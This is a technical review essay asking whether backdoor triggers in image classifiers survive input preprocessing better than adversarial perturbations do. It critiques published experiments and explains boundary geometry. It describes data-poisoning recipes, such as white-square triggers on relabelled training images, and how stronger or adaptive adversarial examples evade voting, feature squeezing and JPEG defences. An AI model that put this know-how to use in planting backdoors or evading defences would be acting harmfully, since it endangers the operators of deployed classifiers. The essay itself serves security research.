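# Do backdoor triggers survive input preprocessing better than adversarial perturbations?

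## Backdoor examples, adversarial examples and input preprocessing

Adversarial examples and backdoors are two ways for an attacker to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, that an attacker has altered so that an untampered model misclassifies it. A backdoor is a flaw that an attacker plants in the model, usually by tampering with its training data. The model behaves normally unless an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, in which case it gives the answer the attacker wants. An input that contains the trigger is called a backdoor example.

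Backdoor and adversarial attacks both require someone to submit a modified input. Input preprocessing, which means blurring, resizing or compressing every input before the model classifies it, might remove the modification in either case. It takes little computation and needs no retraining or access to the model's internals. This matters because, as *Lite-BD* (Miah and Bi, 2026) points out, some people use a model as an online service and can only send it queries. A common view in machine-learning security is that preprocessing works against adversarial examples but fails against backdoors, because triggers are more robust.

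### How the two attacks work

Most of the research concerns image classifiers. A classifier is a function f that takes an image x, an array of pixel values, and returns one label from a fixed list.

The maker of an adversarial example takes f as it is. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Can We Mitigate Backdoor Attack Using Adversarial Detection Methods?*, write the attacker's task as an optimisation problem: find the smallest perturbation d such that

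f(x + d) ≠ f(x).

One quick way to find such a d reuses the machinery of training. Training relies on a loss J, a number that is high when the model gives the true label y a low probability, and the trainer adjusts the model's weights to bring J down. The attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to push J up. In the one-step "fast" method, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, compare with slower ones, the altered image is

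x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y)),

where ∇J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Each pixel value moves up or down by ε, whichever direction raises the loss. With values running from 0 to 255 and ε set at 16, a pixel of 100 becomes 116 or 84. Iterative methods take many small steps instead (20 steps of one unit each, for the same ε) and recompute the gradient every time, which gives a finer perturbation. The direction of the change matters far more than its size. Random noise of much greater magnitude, Kurakin and colleagues note, causes far fewer errors. That is one reason to expect a little blurring to help.

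A backdoor attacker changes the model. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data and test data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) likewise distinguishes backdoors from "evasion attacks", the security term for attacks with adversarial examples, which act only once the model is in use. In a typical backdoor attack on a classifier of handwritten digits, Jin and colleagues took 6,000 of the 60,000 training images, put a white square of 4 by 4 pixels near the bottom right corner of each, and labelled them all "1". The model trained on this mixture classified clean digits with 99.11% accuracy, slightly better than the 98.98% of an untampered model, and classified digits with the white square as "1" every time.

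Write f for the clean model, g for the backdoored one and t for the trigger. The attacker wants, for every image x,

g(x) = f(x) and g(x + t) ≠ f(x).

In practice, both conditions hold for most images but not all. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes the more common targeted version, in which the triggered image receives a specific wrong label chosen by the attacker. Backdoor and adversarial attacks differ mainly in the order of events. An adversarial attacker computes the perturbation d for a given image x, whereas a backdoor attacker chooses the trigger t first and then alters the model so that t works across images.

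Jin and colleagues acknowledge exceptions on both sides. Some adversarial perturbations are universal, so a single perturbation d fools the model on most images, and some backdoors use a trigger that varies with the image. Tampering with the model therefore reliably distinguishes a backdoor from an adversarial perturbation, while reuse of a single pattern is only typical of backdoors.

Some triggers transform an image instead of adding a pattern to it. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces x + t with a general operation on x, which also covers triggers that warp the picture slightly or shift its frequency content. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sorts triggers by coverage, among other things. A local trigger occupies a small patch, like the white square in BadNets, the earliest backdoor attack on image classifiers.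 A global trigger covers the whole picture, as in Blended, which mixes in a faint second image, or WaNet, which warps the picture. There is no obvious reason to expect these triggers to respond alike to a blur or a one-pixel shift.

### Input transformations

An input transformation T is a change that the defender makes to every input, so that the system returns f(T(x)) instead of f(x). Defenders use mostly the same transformations against backdoors and adversarial examples, and nearly all of them fall into four families. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction among the defences against adversarial examples. *DeepSweep* (2020) sorts a library of transformations for use against backdoors, including some that others had already used against adversarial examples.

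*Spatial* transformations move the content of an image by flipping, rotating, cropping, or stretching it, or by shrinking it and padding the border. Defenders use them in the hope that a trigger depends on the exact placement of its pixels, which is the reason Miah and Bi give for resizing.

*Compression and quantisation* reduce the precision of an image. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and bit-depth reduction rounds pixel values to fewer levels. With 8 levels instead of 256, the values 96 to 127 become one value, so a pixel that an attacker raised from 100 to 116 ends up the same as if it had not been changed. A pixel lowered from 100 to 84 is rounded to the level below, which makes the change larger.

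*Noise and smoothing* either mask the attacker's pattern with random variation or average it away. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. With a 3 by 3 window, it removes an isolated bright dot, but a white 4 by 4 square on a dark background loses only its four corners. Much of the intuition that triggers are robust rests on this arithmetic, which applies to solid patches but reveals little about triggers that warp the image.

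*Learned reconstruction* uses a second neural network to rebuild the image. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes an early case, ComDefend, in which one network compresses the image and another reconstructs a clean version of it. Some more recent methods add noise to the image and remove it with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. Others shrink the image and enlarge it with a network trained to restore detail. Researchers call this kind of reconstruction purification when its purpose is to remove an attack.

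Miah and Bi tested ten preprocessing operations on backdoored images. They paired most of the operations with a rough inverse, such as blurring then sharpening or rotating then rotating back, because a defence that leaves the image distorted also lowers accuracy on clean inputs.

### Measuring success and failure

*Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered inputs that the model classifies correctly, measured with the defence switched on if there is one. *Attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of attacked inputs for which the model produces the attacker's intended output.

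One of Miah and Bi's results shows why neither clean accuracy nor attack success rate (ASR) is enough. They planted SIG, a backdoor with a faint global trigger, in a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. Without a defence, the model classified 86.6% of clean images correctly and gave the attacker's label to 99.9% of triggered ones (the ASR). ShrinkPad, a defence that shrinks and pads the image, reduced the ASR to 0.1% but also lowered clean accuracy to 74.2%. With ShrinkPad, only 36.1% of triggered images received their correct label, while 63.8% received a wrong label other than the attacker's.

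An evaluation therefore also has to count correct labels on triggered images. Wu and colleagues call this measure robust accuracy and note that its sum with the ASR cannot exceed 1. The choice of score changes the verdict considerably. Their "defense effectiveness rate" runs from 0 to 1, rewarding a fall in ASR and penalising a fall in clean accuracy, and ShrinkPad's result on SIG works out at about 0.94. The same result works out at about 0.62 on their "robust improvement rate", which rewards a rise in correct labels instead. The outcome was worse in Miah and Bi's tests on German traffic signs, where ShrinkPad cut the average ASR from 87.6% to 17.3% but left clean accuracy at 8.2%. At that accuracy the classifier fails on most images, so the low ASR is not evidence that it resists the backdoor.

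Research on adversarial examples often uses a different measure, the *destruction rate*, which Kurakin and colleagues introduced. It is the fraction of successful attacks for which the transformation restores the correct label. An attack counts as successful if the model classified the clean image correctly and the altered image wrongly. Suppose a model classifies 900 clean photographs correctly and an attacker fools it on 600 of them. If compression restores the correct label on 420 of those 600, the destruction rate is 420/600, or 70%.

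Adversarial examples vary, as triggers do, and their destruction rate depends heavily on how the attacker made the perturbation. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images on paper and photographed them with a phone, using only images on which the attack had already worked with high confidence. At ε = 16, the destruction rate was 5.1% for the one-step method and 87.5% for an iterative method that aims at the least likely label.

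Destruction rate counts an adversarial example as destroyed only if the model labels it correctly after preprocessing, whereas ASR falls whenever a triggered input no longer receives the attacker's target label, even if the new label is also wrong. Comparing a backdoor study's ASR with an adversarial study's destruction rate will therefore tend to make the defence look more effective against backdoors than it is.

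### The claim in four parts

In one sentence, the claim is that backdoor triggers survive transformations which destroy adversarial perturbations, and that preprocessing for this reason generally fails against backdoors although it works against adversarial examples. Jin and colleagues state it in nearly this form, as the last of eight remarks on their experiments. It contains four assertions:

1. Triggers survive transformations that adversarial perturbations do not.
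2. Preprocessing generally fails against backdoors.
3. Preprocessing works against adversarial examples.
4. Preprocessing fails against backdoors because triggers are more robust.

One of these can be true without the other. Triggers might survive noise and blur better than adversarial perturbations do, yet a defender could still stop most backdoors with a different transformation. Preprocessing might also fail for reasons unrelated to trigger robustness. In the SIG example, the trigger stopped working almost entirely, but most of the images were still misclassified. If the causal claim is true, the triggers that preprocessing fails to stop should be the ones that are more robust by some independent measure.

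Whether a transformation fails as a defence also depends on its purpose. Wu and colleagues divide defences that operate on incoming inputs into those that recover the correct label and those that detect and reject suspicious inputs. A transformation T can serve either purpose. To detect an attack, the defender compares the model's predictions on an input x and on T(x). If a trigger survives T, the prediction stays the same, and a detector that flags changed predictions will miss it. But a detector that flags predictions that stay unusually stable, when the prediction on a clean image would have changed, may catch it. A robust trigger thus prevents T from restoring the label but may make the attack easier to detect, so a failure to restore labels does not show that transformations are useless against backdoors.

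The timing of the transformation also matters. *SemPurify* (2026) describes DataElixir, a purification method that works on either training data or inputs at inference, when the model is already in use. Cleaning the training data is meant to stop a backdoor from forming, while cleaning a test input is meant to keep an existing backdoor from firing. The claim concerns test inputs, so success on training data is weak evidence for or against it.

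Finally, the comparison depends on what the attacker knows about the defence. A static attack ignores the defence, while an adaptive attack is designed around it. NIST notes that many published defences against adversarial examples were later broken by stronger attacks, and it asks for tests against adaptive attacks. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that JPEG compression fails as a defence when an attacker with full access to the model accounts for it. Backdoor attackers can adapt too, but only before the model leaves their hands. *SemPurify* mentions one such attack, PhysicalBA, which builds physical transformations into the backdoor to make it more robust. The model's owner can later adopt a transformation that the attacker didn't plan for, and the attacker can't then retrain the model. The adversarial attacker usually moves last and can compute a new perturbation against whatever defence is in place.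 Comparing static adversarial examples with triggers hardened in training, or adaptive adversarial examples with ordinary triggers, will mostly measure how well each attacker prepared for the defence.

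## Side-by-side tests on the same tasks

The claim first appeared as the last of seven numbered remarks that close the experiments in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). When they revised the paper and gave it its present title, they inserted a new remark about subtler attacks, and the claim became Remark 8 with its wording unchanged. The journal version, published online in July 2022, has the same remark and the same supporting figure, so revision and peer review added no evidence for the claim.

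Every version also lists "removing perturbation via input preprocessing" as future work, even though Remark 8 gives a general verdict on input transformations. This is because Jin and colleagues set out to find detectors of adversarial examples that would also catch backdoor examples, and they found four. Remark 8 comes from a shorter discussion of methods that worked less well, and is based on two of them, region-based classification and feature squeezing.

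### Models, triggers and adversarial examples

The comparison covers three tasks. The first is the handwritten-digit classifier trained on MNIST, with the white 4 by 4 square as its trigger. The second is a classifier for 43 kinds of German traffic sign (the GTSRB dataset), triggered by a white 5 by 5 square on images of 32 by 32 pixels. The third recognises 83 celebrities in 224 by 224 pixel images from the PubFig collection. Jin and colleagues made two backdoored versions of the face model, one triggered by a small coloured square and the other by a watermark across the whole picture, the only global trigger of the four. The ASR was 97.44% on traffic signs, 100% for the coloured square and 99.89% for the watermark. Clean accuracy stayed within 1.3 percentage points of the untampered models.

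For adversarial examples, Jin and colleagues used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that works. To push an image x towards a wrong label t, the attacker minimises

‖d‖² + c · h(x + d), with h(x′) = max(max Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −k),

where Zᵢ is the model's raw score for label i and the inner maximum runs over all labels except t. The first term keeps the perturbation d small. The second is positive as long as some other label outscores t, and it goes on falling until t leads by k. The attacker tries different values of c and keeps the smallest d that succeeds. With k = 0, the search has no reason to go further once t has drawn level with its nearest rival. A larger k buys a more confident mistake at the price of a larger perturbation. Jin and colleagues do not give their value of k, but they describe their adversarial examples as "very close to the boundary", which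 suggests zero.

### Region-based classification

Region-based classification replaces the model's single answer with a vote over noisy copies of the input. It grew out of an experiment by Cao and Gong (2017) in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*. They took an image of a 0 and used three variants of the Carlini–Wagner attack to make the classifier label it as each of the nine other digits. They sampled 10,000 random points around each adversarial image by changing every pixel slightly. For most of the adversarial images, the classifier labelled a majority of these points 0, the correct digit.

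The defence exploits this in three steps:

1. Make 1,000 copies of the input, adding to each pixel an independent random amount between −r and r (pixel values run from 0 to 1).
2. Classify every copy with the unmodified model.
3. Return the most common label.

Too much noise would spoil clean images as well, so Cao and Gong raised the noise level r in steps of 0.01 until the vote became less accurate on clean validation images than the plain classifier, and kept the last value before that happened. This gave 0.3 for MNIST and 0.02 for CIFAR-10. Clean test accuracy stayed at 99.4% and 90.1%, respectively.

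The test of the defence used 100 images from each dataset, with attacks aimed at each of the nine wrong labels. The Carlini–Wagner attack that minimises Euclidean distance succeeded every time against the undefended classifiers. Against the voting defence, it succeeded in 0.2% of cases on MNIST and 2.6% on CIFAR-10.

### Feature squeezing

In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) compare the model's predictions before and after a transformation they call a "squeezer". If the two sets of label probabilities differ by more than a chosen threshold, the system rejects the input as adversarial. Otherwise it returns the model's answer.

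The squeezers include bit-depth reduction, the median filter, and non-local means. Bit-depth reduction to one bit makes every pixel of a digit either black or white. Non-local means replaces each patch with the average of similar patches elsewhere in the image.

Xu and colleagues first measured how often a squeezer restores the right label after a static attack. Without a defence, the model's accuracy on MNIST was 0% under the Euclidean Carlini–Wagner attack. One-bit rounding raised it to 83% when the attacker aimed at the next digit and 66% when the attacker aimed at the least likely one. On CIFAR-10, a 2 by 2 median filter reached 87% and 83%, respectively. A detector combining several squeezers caught 98% of static adversarial examples on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs), with false alarms on about 5% of clean images. A companion note, *Feature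 Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), reports detection accuracies of 98.80% on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10 for static Carlini–Wagner attacks alone.

### The result for triggers

Jin and colleagues tried both defences on their backdoored models but describe the results only in words. Most noisy copies of a triggered image still received the attacker's label, so the vote returned that label. Squeezing barely changed the model's confidence, so the detector did not flag the triggered images.

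The only result they show is a figure of four triggered images above median-filtered versions of the same images. The triggers are still visible after filtering, and the caption describes the images as "still vulnerable". They don't report the ASR after filtering or voting, the detection rate, the noise level, or the filter size. "Most" copies could mean 55% or 99%, and results may have differed among the four triggers. The paper also describes the added noise as Gaussian, whereas Cao and Gong draw it uniformly from a bounded range. The shape of the noise probably matters little, but its strength matters a great deal, since the value Cao and Gong chose for digits is fifteen times the one they chose for CIFAR-10.

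The reported result for the white square on digits is easy to believe. Noise of at most 0.3 leaves the square's pixels between 0.7 and 1 and the black background between 0 and 0.3, so the square stands out in all 1,000 copies. One-bit rounding does not change the square. This calculation doesn't apply to the watermark, a pattern spread over a photograph of a face, so measurements would have been most useful there.

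### Noise on the weights

The paper measures and compares robustness, but it adds noise to the model instead of the image. In this test, called model mutation, the defender makes 100 altered copies of a classifier by adding Gaussian noise to the weights of its fully connected layers, the final layers that turn detected features into a label. The defender then counts how many copies label a given input differently from the original.

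Jin and colleagues ran 500 each of clean images, adversarial examples and backdoor examples through the altered copies at two noise levels. Under weak noise, many copies changed their predictions on adversarial examples, while clean images and backdoor examples mostly kept their labels. Under strong noise, most clean images changed labels too, but the backdoor examples still kept theirs. Jin and colleagues therefore rank adversarial examples as the most sensitive and backdoor examples as the most robust (Remark 1).

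This ordering gives a two-stage detector. An input whose label changes too often under weak noise is probably adversarial, and one whose label changes too rarely under strong noise probably carries a trigger. The table compares this detector with the three others that Jin and colleagues recommend. "Activation space" predicts a label from each layer of the network and looks for inputs whose predicted label changes between layers. "Kernel density" and "local dimensionality" both measure how far an input's internal features in the network are from those of clean images with the same label. The score is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the detector rates a random malicious input as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

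| Task and trigger | Attack | Model mutation | Activation space | Kernel density | Local dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, white square | Adversarial | 0.976 | 0.999 | 0.855 | 0.925 |
| | Backdoor | 0.927 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.967 |
| Traffic signs, white square | Adversarial | 0.939 | 0.850 | 0.795 | 0.907 |
| | Backdoor | 0.818 | 0.963 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Faces, watermark | Adversarial | 0.849 | 0.945 | 0.780 | 0.851 |
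| | Backdoor | 0.808 | 0.957 | 0.709 | 0.759 |
| Faces, coloured square | Adversarial | 0.925 | 0.945 | 0.808 | 0.829 |
| | Backdoor | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.996 | 0.877 |

Backdoor examples were easier to detect than adversarial ones in 10 of the 16 comparisons, harder in five and equal in one. Three of the five harder cases involved model mutation. Its score of 0.818 on traffic signs means, roughly, that in nearly one in five random pairs of a clean and a triggered image, the clean image was at least as stable. Jin and colleagues attribute this to backdoor examples that lie near the decision boundary and change label as clean images do. Remark 1 therefore describes a tendency with a fair number of exceptions.

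A larger exception appeared when Jin and colleagues replaced the weight noise with dropout, which switches off a random share of the units in the same layers. Triggered faces and traffic signs again kept their labels better than clean ones, but triggered and clean digits were indistinguishable by this measure. Jin and colleagues explain that the digit network is very simple and the backdoor occupies only a few of its neurons. That may be right, but the traffic-sign network is not much larger (about 572,000 parameters against 414,000) and did not have the problem. A trigger that withstands one disturbance of the weights may therefore not withstand another.

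Results from noise on the weights are even weaker evidence about changes to the inputs. Take a model with a single layer, which scores an image x by multiplying each pixel by a weight and adding up the results, w · x. Noise η on the weights changes the score by η · x, while noise ν on the pixels changes it by w · ν. The first depends on how large the pixel values are and the second on how large the weights are, so an image's score can change little under one and a lot under the other. In addition, Jin and colleagues disturbed only the fully connected layers, so the earlier layers could still recognise the trigger perfectly. A blur or a shift acts before those earlier layers and may prevent them from recognising the trigger, and a test that leaves the image unchanged cannot measure this effect.

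Jin and colleagues treated unusual stability when model weights were changed as a warning sign. They do not report trying the same with noisy or squeezed images, so their conclusion about voting and squeezing applies only to the versions designed for adversarial examples.

### Perturbation size

Even with full numbers, perturbation size would seriously confound the comparison. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises its perturbation, whereas these backdoors were trained without minimising the trigger. The adversarial perturbations could therefore be more fragile than the triggers simply because they are smaller.

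The digit task allows a rough check. Turning 16 black pixels white is a change of Euclidean size √16 = 4, about twice the 2.01 average of the successful Carlini–Wagner perturbations that Cao and Gong made against their plain digit classifier. The gap is much wider for colour images. Turning a 5 by 5 patch from mid-grey to white raises 75 values (25 pixels in three colour channels) by 0.5 each, a change of size about 4.3. On CIFAR-10, whose images have the same dimensions as the traffic signs, the average Carlini–Wagner perturbation measured 0.19.

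Cao and Gong also tested stronger adversarial attacks by raising k, while still attacking the plain classifier and ignoring the vote. On MNIST, the success rate against the vote rose from 0.2% to 100% at a k of about 20. The perturbations were 70% larger on average, at roughly 3.4, which is still below the white square's 4. When they kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image, the average was 2.65. On CIFAR-10, a 100% success rate took perturbations twice as large as before, still a small fraction of the size of a white patch. So an adversarial perturbation no larger than these triggers can survive the defence that Jin and colleagues cite as proof of the difference. The two papers use different models, so the sizes are only roughly comparable. Cao and Gong add that many of the more heavily perturbed digits had become hard for a person to read, so the true success rate on MNIST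 is below 100%.

*Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that adversarial examples made with stronger settings of existing attacks also evade feature squeezing's combined detector, with little visible distortion.

Survival depends on more than the size of the perturbation. Cao and Gong also enlarged the perturbations in existing adversarial examples without changing their direction. On MNIST, this got at most 64% of the examples past the vote, and reaching that rate required doubling the perturbations. Running a new search with a higher k got more examples past the vote with smaller perturbations. Enlarging the perturbations too much moved some images into the region of a third label, where a targeted attack fails.

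Survival also depends on how the change is spread across the image and how large it is at each pixel. Some adversarial attacks change a few pixels drastically, much as a white-square trigger does. One of them, JSMA, changed 72 pixels per digit on average. It beat Cao and Gong's vote 53% of the time on MNIST and 78% on CIFAR-10, with no knowledge of the defence. Xu and colleagues tested a Carlini–Wagner variant that minimises the number of altered pixels. It changed about 5% of the pixels in a digit, some by almost the full range from black to white, and one-bit rounding restored none of the labels. Rounding leaves pixels that are already black or white unchanged, which is also why it fails on the white square. A 3 by 3 median filter restored 67% of these labels when the attacker aimed at the next digit and 59% when the attacker aimed at the least likely one. The altered pixels can be scattered,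 unlike those of a solid square. For this pair of attacks, the filter's effect depends on whether the changes are scattered or compact, not on whether the model was tampered with.

The opposite check would be to test triggers as faint as adversarial perturbations. Jin and colleagues partly did this in their revised paper by adding two backdoors with less visible triggers. The input-aware attack computes a different trigger for each image, and the hidden-trigger attack plants the backdoor through training images that show no visible trigger. Jin and colleagues also added a universal adversarial perturbation, but they ran only the four recommended detectors on the new attacks and did not test voting or squeezing on them.

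The mutation scores from that round are uneven. For the input-aware backdoor, the AUC was 0.957 on digits, 0.882 on traffic signs and 0.658 on faces. The score on faces is fairly close to chance, so the triggered images there were only slightly more stable than clean ones. The hidden-trigger backdoor scored between 0.828 and 0.990, although on faces it had reduced the model's clean accuracy to 35.63%. If using the same pattern on every image were enough to make an attack robust, universal perturbations should also resist weak noise on the weights, and mutation should detect them less well than Carlini–Wagner examples. It did so on traffic signs (0.781 against 0.939), but it detected them slightly better on digits, and on faces its score fell between its two scores for Carlini–Wagner examples.

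A fair experiment would make adversarial and triggered versions of the same images, with changes of matching size, pass both through the same transformations, and count how many of each still receive the attacker's label. It would also vary k for the adversarial examples and trigger strength for the backdoor examples. Such an experiment would not be hard to run, but no later study of image classifiers appears to have published one. If a gap remained at equal size, the most likely explanation would be the one Jin and colleagues offer, that training on the trigger leaves backdoor examples further from the decision boundary.

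## Geometric explanations of the difference

Jin and colleagues attribute the robustness of triggers to how far past the decision boundary the altered images end up. A minimal adversarial perturbation moves an image only just past the boundary. A trigger has to work even on the images that start furthest from the attacker's class, so it moves most of the others well past the boundary. Training also moves the boundary. Jin and colleagues illustrate the argument with a drawing of a two-class model but do not measure distances to the boundary.

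### A worked example

Suppose a model computes a score s(x) = w · x + b and gives an image the attacker's label when the score is positive. A clean image scores −1. Adding a pattern p changes the score by w · p. An adversarial perturbation that adds 1.05 raises the score to 0.05, just past the boundary at zero, while a trigger that adds 8 raises it to 7.

Now suppose a filter leaves the rest of the image alone and weakens the pattern, so that a fraction q of it remains. The score becomes

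−1 + q(w · p),

which is positive only if q is greater than 1/(w · p). For the adversarial perturbation this threshold is 1/1.05, or about 0.95, so the filter restores the correct label by removing about 5% of the pattern. For the trigger the threshold is 1/8, and the filter has to remove 87.5%.

The trigger's contribution of 8 depends on both the pixels in p and the weights in w. In *A Tale of Evil Twins*, Pang, Shen and colleagues (2020) write both attacks as versions of one optimisation problem, where the backdoor attacker can adjust the weights as well as the input. Training can put large weights where the trigger appears, so a faint trigger may have a large effect. Such training may need little poisoned data. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) reports that relabelling a few training examples in the thinly populated region between two classes can shift the boundary there with little effect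 on the rest of the model.

The same arithmetic applies to any pattern that adds 8, whether or not anyone has tampered with the model. An adversarial perturbation of that strength also survives until the filter has removed 87.5% of it. Attackers who ignore the defence have no reason to make a perturbation that strong, but Cao and Gong did something similar in their stronger attacks, which were designed to make the model more confident in its mistake.

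A high score also doesn't protect a trigger that works in only one place. Suppose the trigger is a square of four white pixels on a black background, each with value 1, and the model has a weight of 2 at each of those positions and zero at the positions beside them. The trigger contributes 4 × 1 × 2 = 8. If the defender shifts the image by two pixels, the square is as bright as before, but it lands on zero weights and contributes nothing. The score falls back to −1, assuming the rest of the image still scores the same. Most image classifiers apply the same small pattern detectors across the whole picture, so they should tolerate some movement, but experiments have found triggers that fail after a shift of a few pixels.

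### What training on the trigger guarantees

For a linear model, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, prove that a successful trigger must be stronger than a minimal adversarial perturbation. Their model computes one score per label, w_s · x for the image's true label s and w_a · x for the attacker's label a. Assume that after training, every training image receives its assigned label with a lead of at least τ over any other label. For a clean image x, this means

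w_s · x − w_a · x ≥ τ.

The attacker has also put a copy of x with trigger v into the training set under label a, so

w_a · (x + v) − w_s · (x + v) ≥ τ.

Adding the two inequalities gives

w_a · v − w_s · v ≥ 2τ.

The trigger has to cancel the true label's lead and then build a lead of τ for the attacker's label, whereas a minimal adversarial perturbation only has to cancel the lead. If the true label leads by m on the clean image, the trigger must contribute at least m + τ, so it can lose at least a fraction τ/(m + τ) of its strength before the true label returns. That fraction is 50% when m = τ but only 25% when m = 3τ, compared with 87.5% in the worked example. In practice, many images will tolerate a larger loss, because the same v has to work on the image with the largest lead.

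In the proof, triggered and clean images both have a lead of at least τ, so it does not show that triggered images are further from the boundary. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that triggered images are further away because the model overfits to the trigger. The trigger is the same in every poisoned image, whereas photographs of birds differ in species, angle and lighting. They argue that this overfitting raises the score of the attacker's label and lowers all the others.

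They illustrate the effect with points in a plane, divided into three classes of 500 training points each. Adding 10 poisoned points gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 92%, and adding 100 gave 99%. In both cases, the largest lead the attacker's label reached anywhere in the plane was much larger than the largest lead of the other labels, and the contrast was stronger with 100 poisoned points. However, the largest lead need not occur at a triggered input.

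Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, measured the lead on triggered images directly. They put a small red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, relabelled those images, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data, so the number of poisoned images varied by chance between models. Models trained on more poisoned images had a larger average lead for the attacker's label on other triggered images. The lead on clean images did not change with the number of poisoned images.

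This is the best direct evidence that training pushes triggered images away from the boundary, but the effect levels off. In another experiment, with 5% of the images poisoned, Khaddaj and colleagues trained on random halves of the data, and the lead no longer depended on how many poisoned images each half contained. The dependence returned when they trained on 30% of the data instead.

### Measured distances to the boundary

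In *MDTD*, Rajabi, Niu and colleagues (2023) compared clean and triggered images by their certified radius, the radius of the largest ball around an input in which the model's prediction stays the same. They estimated this radius by adding Gaussian noise to 200 clean and 200 triggered images for each of six triggers on five datasets. On CIFAR-10, the average radius was 0.015 for clean images, 0.875 for images with a BadNets trigger, and 0.308 for those with a blended trigger.

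Triggered images had the larger average in 29 of the 30 comparisons. The exception was a trigger labelled "L2 inv" on traffic signs, which averaged 0.239 against 0.308 for clean images. The distributions can overlap even where the averages differ. On the same traffic signs, a watermark trigger averaged 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.235, while the clean images had a standard deviation of 0.326. Seven of the triggered averages were exactly 0.893, probably the highest value the estimate could return, and had almost no spread.

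A radius estimated from noise cannot independently explain why triggers survive noise, because it measures much the same thing as that survival. Rajabi and colleagues partly avoid this circularity with a detector that measures the size of the adversarial perturbation needed to change an input's label. They also tested attackers who retrained the model to move triggered images closer to the decision boundary and clean images away from it. This made the triggers harder to detect but reduced clean accuracy or attack success.

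*Model X-ray* (2024) reports that in backdoored models, the regions that receive the attacker's label expand around clean images, so even a minor change to a clean image can produce that label. A transformation could therefore cause new errors on clean inputs while leaving the trigger intact.

Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Smoothing*, tested whether only planted triggers have this stability. They made 250 noisy copies of each input and computed

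W = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of copies that receive label i. W is zero if all the copies agree and about 0.69 if they split evenly between two labels. It was lower for images with a working trigger than for clean ones. Across a set of backdoored CIFAR-10 models, W had a correlation of −0.77 with the backdoor's success rate, so better-learned triggers were more stable.

Grosse and colleagues also tested patterns that no one had trained the model on. They generated these with Neural Cleanse, a backdoor detection method that searches a trained model for one small pattern that makes it give every image the same label. They ran it on both clean and backdoored models, and their stability test flagged all the resulting patterns as triggers. A clean model can therefore respond to an adversarial pattern about as stably as a backdoored model responds to its trigger.

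Universal adversarial perturbations, which can give different images different wrong labels, were less stable than clean images on CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST, the test barely distinguished the two.

### Random noise and worst-case perturbations

How much random noise it takes to change a label depends on the distance to the boundary and the number of pixel values. Let ‖r*‖ be the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the label of an image with d pixel values, and ‖r_random‖ the length needed in a direction chosen at random. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, show that, up to a constant factor and with high probability,

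‖r_random‖ ≈ √d · ‖r*‖.

Only movement at right angles to a flat boundary brings an image closer to it, and a random vector in d dimensions typically has only about 1/√d of its length along any given direction. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so random noise has to be about 55 times as long as the worst-case perturbation to cross the boundary. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) studied the linear case, and Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard later extended the proof to curved boundaries with sufficiently small curvature.

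They also proved an intermediate result, for an attacker who searches for the worst perturbation within a randomly chosen subspace of m dimensions. The required length is about √(d/m) · ‖r*‖, which is only 10 times the worst-case length when m is 1% of d. In tests on four networks, with m between a hundredth and a quarter of d, the measured lengths averaged 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted ones.

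Because of the √d factor, a clean image near the boundary can keep its label when a defender adds noise much larger than the adversarial perturbation that would change the label. Suppose the noise in the worked example shifts the score by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 1. The clean image at −1 then changes label in about 16% of noisy copies. The adversarial example at 0.05 gets its correct label back in about 48% of copies, while the triggered image at 7 does so in about one in a trillion.

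These figures explain why noise makes adversarial examples unstable, but not why a vote over noisy copies corrects them. If 48% of the copies have the correct label, the attacker's label still wins the vote. Cao and Gong's vote corrected most of their static adversarial examples, so the region around those examples cannot have been split in half by a flat boundary. The wrong label may have occupied a narrow wedge, with the correct label on most sides. Fawzi and colleagues note that corners where several boundaries meet can be very sharp even in a linear classifier, so a wedge is compatible with their result. It is a conjecture that such wedges explain why voting works.

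The √d result applies only to random directions. A blur or a one-pixel shift changes an image systematically, and for some triggers it may directly alter what the model responds to. Surviving noise is therefore weak evidence that a trigger will survive other kinds of preprocessing.

### Triggers as robust features

Another explanation is that adversarial perturbations exploit fragile features the classifier has learned, while a trigger gives it a conspicuous, robust one. A fragile feature predicts the label well, but a tiny change to the image can reverse it.

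Khaddaj and colleagues argue that, without assumptions about the data, a trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature. They pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats without changing any labels, and the trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to other images. Adding a tennis ball to an image has a similar effect on ImageNet models trained on untampered data. These results support treating a trigger as a feature, but do not show that the feature is robust.

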